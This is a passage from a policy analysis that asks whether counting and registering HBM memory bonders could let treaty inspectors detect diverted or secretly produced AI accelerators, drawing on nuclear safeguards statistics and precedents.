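Baker writes that the older nuclear safeguards concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Heinonen lists the Soviet centrifuge program, which went undetected for years, and later surprises in Iraq, Libya, Syria and North Korea. A secret nuclear plant can leave traces of uranium, but even with such traces, he expected laboratory analysis and a second round of samples to take about three months if Iran tried to hide its work. By comparison, the bonders in the example could make the memory for 100,000 accelerators in two weeks at their normal rate.

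Better machines can also make a fixed limit obsolete. When President Obama defended the deal, he said he expected Iran to have advanced centrifuges in years 13 to 15, by which time breakout times "would have shrunk almost down to zero", according to the Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?*. *Strategic Simplicity* assumes that Iran's newer centrifuges produce about 6 SWU a year, six times the output of an IR-1, and notes that Iran was installing about six cascades a month in 2025. At that pace, even a deal that left Iran with no installed centrifuges and no enriched uranium would give a breakout time of only six or seven months, compared with about twelve under the original deal, which left 5,060 machines running.

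This result assumes that Iran has enough centrifuges in storage or can make them quickly, and inspectors have had no way to check this since 2021. An agreement on bonders would start with a similar gap. Memory makers and packaging firms have bought these machines for years without reporting them to any inspector, and some of the machines are already in China. Resold machines would be hard to trace even with the toolmakers' records. Inspectors would need to establish how many bonders exist, and where, before they could infer much about undeclared lines from their first count of a declared one.

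## Whether a tool count could reveal a hidden stockpile

A country could build a hidden stockpile of accelerators by diverting them from a declared line or by running an undeclared line with bonders that inspectors had never counted. To find diversion, inspectors compare their estimate of a line's output with the country's declaration, so they need a precise estimate. They need a complete list of machines to find an undeclared line.

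The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes two forms of diversion. If a country declares an accelerator and later removes it, the production figures agree and only a check of the stock can reveal the loss. A country can also leave an accelerator undeclared from the start, in which case the stock matches the records and only an estimate of production can reveal a gap.

### How small a gap inspectors could see

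Suppose the country in the example makes 2.77 million accelerators, declares 2.67 million and hides 100,000. The gap is 3.6% of output. Inspectors have to choose how large a gap justifies an alarm. Lowering the threshold catches more diversions but also produces more false alarms about honest countries.

A common standard allows 5% false alarms and requires a 95% chance of detection. On a bell curve, the alarm threshold must then be 1.645 standard errors above zero, and the true gap must be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold:

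**smallest detectable gap = 3.29 × standard error**

To detect a gap of 3.6%, inspectors need a standard error of about 1.1%, or 30,000 accelerators.

Nuclear inspectors have used the same formula. *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion?* (Lyman, 2005) describes a 1990 calculation for Japan's Rokkasho plant, which was built to extract plutonium from spent fuel. With a measurement error of 1% and one full inventory a year, the smallest detectable loss was 246 kilograms of plutonium. Inspectors treat eight kilograms as a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, so more than 30 bombs' worth could have gone missing undetected.

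The bonder estimate is far less precise than that. Its band of ×/÷ 1.73 corresponds to a standard error of about 33%. With errors this large, it is easier to work with ratios. Inspectors would raise an alarm when their estimate exceeded 1.73 times the declaration, and true output would have to be 1.73 times higher again for a 95% chance of detection. In general:

**smallest detectable diversion = true output × (1 − 1 ÷ band²)**

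For the example, this is 1.84 million accelerators, two-thirds of everything the country makes.

| Accelerators diverted | Share of output | Standard error needed | Band needed | Chance of detection with ×/÷ 1.73 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.4% | 0.1% | ×/÷ 1.002 | 5% |
| 100,000 | 3.6% | 1.1% | ×/÷ 1.02 | 6% |
| 1,000,000 | 36% | 14% | ×/÷ 1.25 | 38% |

For diversions of the two smaller sizes, a tool count is hardly better than raising an alarm at random one year in twenty, which would catch 5% of them. It is meaningfully better at detecting a diversion of a million accelerators, but the chance of detection in any one year is still below 50%.

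Lyman thinks nuclear inspectors should accept more false alarms, as travelers do at airport security. If inspectors of accelerator production accepted a false alarm rate of 20% instead of 5%, their chance of noticing a million missing accelerators would rise from 38% to 69%. But their chance of noticing 100,000 would be only 23%, barely above the false alarm rate. If they tested 20 honest factories a year, they would wrongly suspect about four of them. At a false alarm rate of 1%, which the IAEA gives as an example, the chance of noticing a million falls to 16%.

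### Why waiting for more data helps less than it seems

Inspectors could average several years of estimates. As with repeated timings of the bonders, this would shrink random errors but not a bias:

**error of the average = √(random error² ÷ years + bias²)**

If the 33% error were entirely random, inspectors would need almost 900 years of data to detect a diversion of 100,000 accelerators a year. Even that is too optimistic, because much of the error is not random. An inspector who assumes the wrong bonder speed this year will probably assume it again next year.

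Suppose better instruments cut the random error to 3%. The table shows the smallest yearly diversion that inspectors would have a 95% chance of detecting, first with no bias and then with a possible bias of 2%.

| Years of data | Smallest yearly diversion, no bias | Total hidden by then | Smallest yearly diversion, 2% bias | Total hidden by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 260,000 | 260,000 | 310,000 | 310,000 |
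| 4 | 133,000 | 534,000 | 219,000 | 875,000 |
| 9 | 90,000 | 806,000 | 196,000 | 1.8 million |

As inspectors average over more years, they can detect smaller yearly diversions, but a larger stockpile can build up before they do. Averaging therefore suits a treaty meant to establish whether a country cheats habitually. It does little for a treaty whose parties would consider 100,000 hidden accelerators dangerous, since the country could finish collecting them long before the average became precise enough to reveal the diversion.

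With a 2% bias, no amount of data would reveal a diversion of less than about 176,000 a year. The IAEA corrects this kind of error by measuring a standard, an object whose true value is already known. On a bonding line, inspectors could count a batch of DRAM dies by hand, watch the bonders stack them and compare the result with the machines' records. The operator would know which batch the inspectors were watching, so some bias might remain.

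### How many bonders a secret line needs

An undeclared line does not change the gap between estimated and declared output at the factories inspectors visit. How much the line can produce depends on how many bonders the country can keep out of the count. At the example's 27,700 accelerators per bonder, the country would need to hide only four bonders to make more than 100,000 accelerators.

| Hidden accelerators | Bonders to make them in one year | Range across the ×/÷ 1.73 band | Bonders to make them in four years |
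|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 4 | 3–7 | 1 |
| 1,000,000 | 36 | 21–62 | 9 |

The wide range in the estimate matters less for detecting a hidden stockpile than for detecting diversion, because inspectors have to account for almost every bonder whether 100,000 accelerators take three or seven of them.

Toolmakers build these machines in the hundreds. Hanmi planned to raise the capacity of its newest factory from 264 bonders in 2024 to 420 in 2025, according to TrendForce's *Hanmi Semiconductor to Launch 2.5D TC Bonders* (2024). Actual sales may have been much lower. MarketPublishers, a seller of market research, estimates that toolmakers sold 152 bonders for HBM worldwide in 2024, for about $1.2 million each. Its methods are unclear, and Hanmi's capacity may include bonders for other products, so neither figure is a reliable count of new memory bonders.

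Thirty-six bonders would be 24% of those 152 sales, or 9% of Hanmi's planned capacity for 2025. A country would have trouble buying that many in one year without anyone noticing. Four bonders would be only 3% of the sales, or 1% of the capacity, and the two published totals differ by far more than four bonders.

The share will probably shrink further. In July, Park's *한미반도체, '창사 최대' 8공장 추진…AI 반도체 슈퍼사이클 선제 대응* (2026) reported that Hanmi planned an eighth factory more than six times the size of its seventh, which was still under construction. A month later, the company announced it was buying a site in Incheon for $91.4 million. DIGITIMES's *韓美半導體9,140萬美元買廠擴產 2027躍全球鍵合機最大生產基地* (2026) describes the site as the world's largest production base for bonders from 2027.

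### How many machines can go missing from a register

Governments could require a register of every bonder. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would provide a legal basis, since it bars parties from selling or transferring chipmaking equipment unless the treaty's technical body authorizes and tracks the transfer. Sales to countries outside the agreement would face a presumption of denial. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) includes equipment for HBM and CoWoS packaging in its tracking plan. It proposes machine tags, supplier audits and penalties for inventories that do not match.

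If the world had 1,000 memory bonders and the register were 99% complete, the ten missing machines could support 277,000 accelerators a year. To keep hidden production below 100,000 a year, inspectors could miss at most three machines, so the register would have to be at least 99.7% complete.

Public sales records fall well short of this. TrendForce relayed an estimate that SK Hynix's June 2026 order from Hanmi was for 15 machines, which assumes a price of 3 billion won each. At 4 billion won, the price TrendForce gave for ASMPT's bonders in 2025, the same money would buy 11. Those four extra machines are enough for 100,000 accelerators a year.

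Some sales, such as the Taiwanese contract that Lee Hyung-doo reported, do not appear in public filings. If the disclosure threshold was 5% of Hanmi's 2025 revenue of 577 billion won, a sale of nine bonders at 3 billion won each could have gone unreported. The register would therefore need the toolmakers' complete shipping records, including serial numbers.

A tool count would also need to list bond heads. ASMPT's machines for SK Hynix have two heads each, so an order for seven machines includes 14 heads. A country might take heads from declared machines, report them as worn out and install them in frames that no inspector had seen.

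Inspectors then have to check that the registered machines are still where they should be. The IAEA uses this formula to decide how many items to check:

**sample size = N × (1 − β^(1 ÷ D))**

*N* is the number of items on the list, *D* is the number that would have to be missing to matter, and *β* is the acceptable chance of overlooking all of them. For a 95% chance of finding at least one of four missing bonders among 1,000, inspectors would have to visit 528 machines, so they might as well check them all. If 36 were missing, 80 visits would be enough.

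Even a perfect check of the listed machines would miss a bonder that was never registered. Finding one takes other evidence, such as a toolmaker's invoice or an employee willing to talk.

### Measurements that would narrow the estimate

On declared lines, the precision of the estimate depends mostly on how late in production inspectors can count. The table assumes a perfect count at each point and uses the example's uncertainty bands for everything after it.

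| What inspectors count perfectly | Band that remains | Smallest detectable diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Bonders | ×/÷ 1.71 | 1.8 million |
| Bonds | ×/÷ 1.11 | 530,000 |
| Working memory stacks | ×/÷ 1.05 | 260,000 |
| Working accelerators | None | Any |

Counting bonds brings the largest improvement, and the machines' own logs are the natural place to get that number.

A log of every bond removes the errors in speed and running hours, which together cause 93% of the variance. It helps detect only the diversion of output from declared bonders, because an undeclared bonder sends no log to inspectors. Full logs would also reveal temperatures, cycle times and possibly failures at each layer, which competitors would like to know. A sealed counter that recorded only the running total of bonds would reveal much less.

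Inspectors must be able to trust the counter. The IAEA requires measures to confirm that data from its own instruments come from the right device and that no one has altered them. Inspectors could also borrow the IAEA's "mailbox" system from nuclear fuel factories. The operator submits production data in near real time, before knowing whether inspectors will come, and inspectors arrive at short notice on random days. An operator who slowed the bonders only during visits would leave a visible drop in the data.

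Random visits could also catch a short surge if they were frequent enough. If a country ran its bonders secretly for ten days a year, at least one of 12 random one-day visits would have a 28% chance of falling during the surge. With 52 visits, the chance would be 76%.

Inspectors can check the logs against the materials used on the line. If the example's factories use film-based bonding, their 315 million bonds a year would use enough film to cover about 526,000 wafers, or 37,000 square meters. Memory for 100,000 extra accelerators would use enough to cover another 19,000 wafers. Inspectors could detect that difference only if they knew the factory's normal waste to within about 1%, so film is more useful for exposing large falsifications of the logs than small ones. A factory that uses mass reflow consumes flux and molding epoxy instead.

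Nozzles, the replaceable tips that hold the dies, are a weaker measure. If each nozzle lasted 500,000 bonds, an invented figure, the example's bonders would use about 630 a year. Making the extra accelerators would take only 23 more, and the operator could avoid buying those by using each nozzle 4% longer.

Unlike logs, material purchases can point to an undeclared line. If a supplier's records show more film going into a country than its declared factories use, inspectors have a reason to look for another factory. Firms lose a moderate amount of secrecy, because purchases reveal their production volume and bonding method but not the settings that make the process work.

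**Sampled stock audits** target false claims about scrap and inventory, and so reduce the error in yield. To divert memory for 100,000 accelerators, the country in the example would need about 842,000 good stacks. If it reported them as scrap, its declared scrap would rise from 3.0 million stacks to 3.8 million. Inspectors who asked to see 14 randomly chosen scrap stacks would have a 95% chance of asking for at least one that was missing. For 10,000 accelerators, 110 checks would be enough for the same chance.

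The same method works for finished accelerators. If 100,000 of 2.77 million declared accelerators had left their data centers, checking 83 at random would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missing. An audit needs far fewer checks to find missing accelerators than missing bonders because many more accelerators would be missing.

These small samples are enough only if the factory numbers each stack and keeps its scrap until inspectors have chosen what to test. The country could also substitute dummy stacks built from rejected dies, which a memory factory has in plenty. Nuclear inspectors have a similar worry about dummy fuel assemblies. If a test recognized a dummy only half the time, inspectors would need 28 checks instead of 14. Testing is also more intrusive than counting boxes because it might expose a company's defects and designs.

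Audits can detect only diversion, and only when it leaves false records. If a factory left some stacks out of its records, an audit would still find every recorded stack. To detect the omission, inspectors would have to compare the number of DRAM dies entering the line with the number leaving it in stacks and scrap.

**Serial-number registers.** A register is the only one of these measurements aimed mainly at undeclared lines. It removes the error in the number of machines, but doing so barely changes the estimate for a declared line. Ordinary serial plates may be easy to swap. Scher and Thiergart warn that basic serial numbers on chips are "not adversarially robust" and suggest identities secured by a cryptographic key or by physical features that no one can copy. Bonders would need something similar, perhaps with tamper-evident seals.

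The secrets a register would expose are mostly commercial. Orders show which supplier a company has chosen and how fast it is expanding. Governments could limit access to the register to inspectors, but the inspectors would still learn about expansion plans months before they became public.

For inspections of AI data centers, Scher and Thiergart suggest using inspectors who live on site and have limited contact with their home country. The same arrangement could protect bonder logs. IAEA visits to centrifuge plants are another precedent, since inspectors can enter the enrichment halls at short notice under rules that protect the technology.

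### The value of a rough limit

A tool count that cannot reveal 100,000 accelerators can still rule out much larger programs. To match the 5.9 million accelerators that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce in 2026, a country would need about 213 bonders like those in the example. No one could buy, staff and supply that many in secret for long. This limit would reassure a government worried about a rival secretly overtaking it, even if smaller violations remained possible.

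The limit set by a tool count applies before accelerators are dispersed. Koopmanschap and Barten report that satellites can reliably find data centers above about 10 megawatts, equivalent to 10,000 H100s. A satellite-image classifier missed all four data centers below that size in its sample. A hundred H100s fit in a 12-meter container with no distinctive equipment outside. A country could scatter 100,000 accelerators over hundreds of ordinary buildings, but the memory for them has to pass through a small number of bonders first.

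Tool counts also help inspectors judge other evidence. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further work. If an intelligence agency or informant claimed that a country had secretly made those million chips in one year, they should also be able to explain where the country got the 36 bonders and 66,000 interposer wafers needed. If they can't, the claim is probably wrong.

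Accounting sometimes works when other safeguards fail. Lyman describes a broken pipe at Thorp, a British reprocessing plant, that leaked 83 cubic meters of solution containing about 190 kilograms of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the plant's accounting staff gave the first warning after noticing that too little material was reaching the next stage. But that was eight months after the leak began, which would be too slow for a treaty that requires an early response.

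Finally, a register makes cheating riskier. Four bonders cost about $5 million at MarketPublishers' average price, which is trivial for a government. But the country also has to deceive a toolmaker or find a reseller, and then run the machines without the maker's engineers. If each year carried a 20% chance of exposure, the chance over four years would be 59%. The 20% is only an illustration, and the IAEA calls deterrence "essentially non-quantifiable".

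### Objections to relying on tool counts

The most serious difficulty is that a secret line needs so few bonders. Four are enough to make 100,000 accelerators a year, and inspectors are unlikely ever to be sure they have found every bonder in a large country.

One reply is that making accelerators with four bonders would also take about 210,000 working logic dies, at two per package and 95% packaging yield. Koopmanschap and Barten consider secret factories for such dies infeasible today, so the dies would have to come from a declared fab or from abroad. This is a good reason to monitor logic fabs as well, but much of the objection still stands, because counting bonders is less necessary if inspectors can account for every logic die and will not account for the missing dies if they can't.

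The register would also start late. TrendForce relayed reports in April 2025 that Chinese memory makers were ordering more bonders as they expanded production of HBM2. Those machines will be years old before any treaty takes effect. Governments could first let countries declare old machines without penalty, then compare the declarations with toolmakers' records. That should find most bonders sold directly by large toolmakers, but it would work less well for machines that were resold or that a country had built itself.

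A country could also avoid the machines on the register. Some factories can stack memory with ordinary placement tools and an oven, and half of Huawei's expected 2026 output uses no HBM. New suppliers are also arriving, such as LG Electronics, which TrendForce reports is developing hybrid bonders for HBM and plans mass production by 2028. Inspectors could widen the register to include every machine that might do the job, but they would then be tracking much of an industry that had $6 billion in equipment sales in 2025, according to SEMI. Most of those machines have nothing to do with AI, and each missing one would create another false alarm.

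No register would account for memory that a country had stockpiled beforehand, such as China's 13 million foreign stacks. The parties could declare and seal such stocks when the treaty began, but inspectors would have to find them first, and a stack of memory is much easier to hide than a bonder.

Even when inspectors find a discrepancy, they may not act on it. By 1994, a plutonium fuel plant at Tokai in Japan could not precisely locate about 69 kilograms of its plutonium. The operator said it was stuck inside the equipment, but the instruments used to measure it there had an error of about 15%, so the IAEA could not rule out that a bomb's worth was missing. According to Lyman, the operator refused to cut open the equipment until an advocacy group made the discrepancy public. Cleaning and replacing the equipment cost $100 million, and the operator took until November 1996 to reduce the unexplained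 amount to less than ten kilograms.

A memory factory's operator could offer similar explanations, such as a bad batch or unfinished packages. The parties could reduce the delay by agreeing in advance that inspectors could count the factory's entire stock within, say, 30 days if an unexplained gap exceeded a set size. The factory could still make the memory for another 228,000 accelerators in those 30 days at the example's normal rate.
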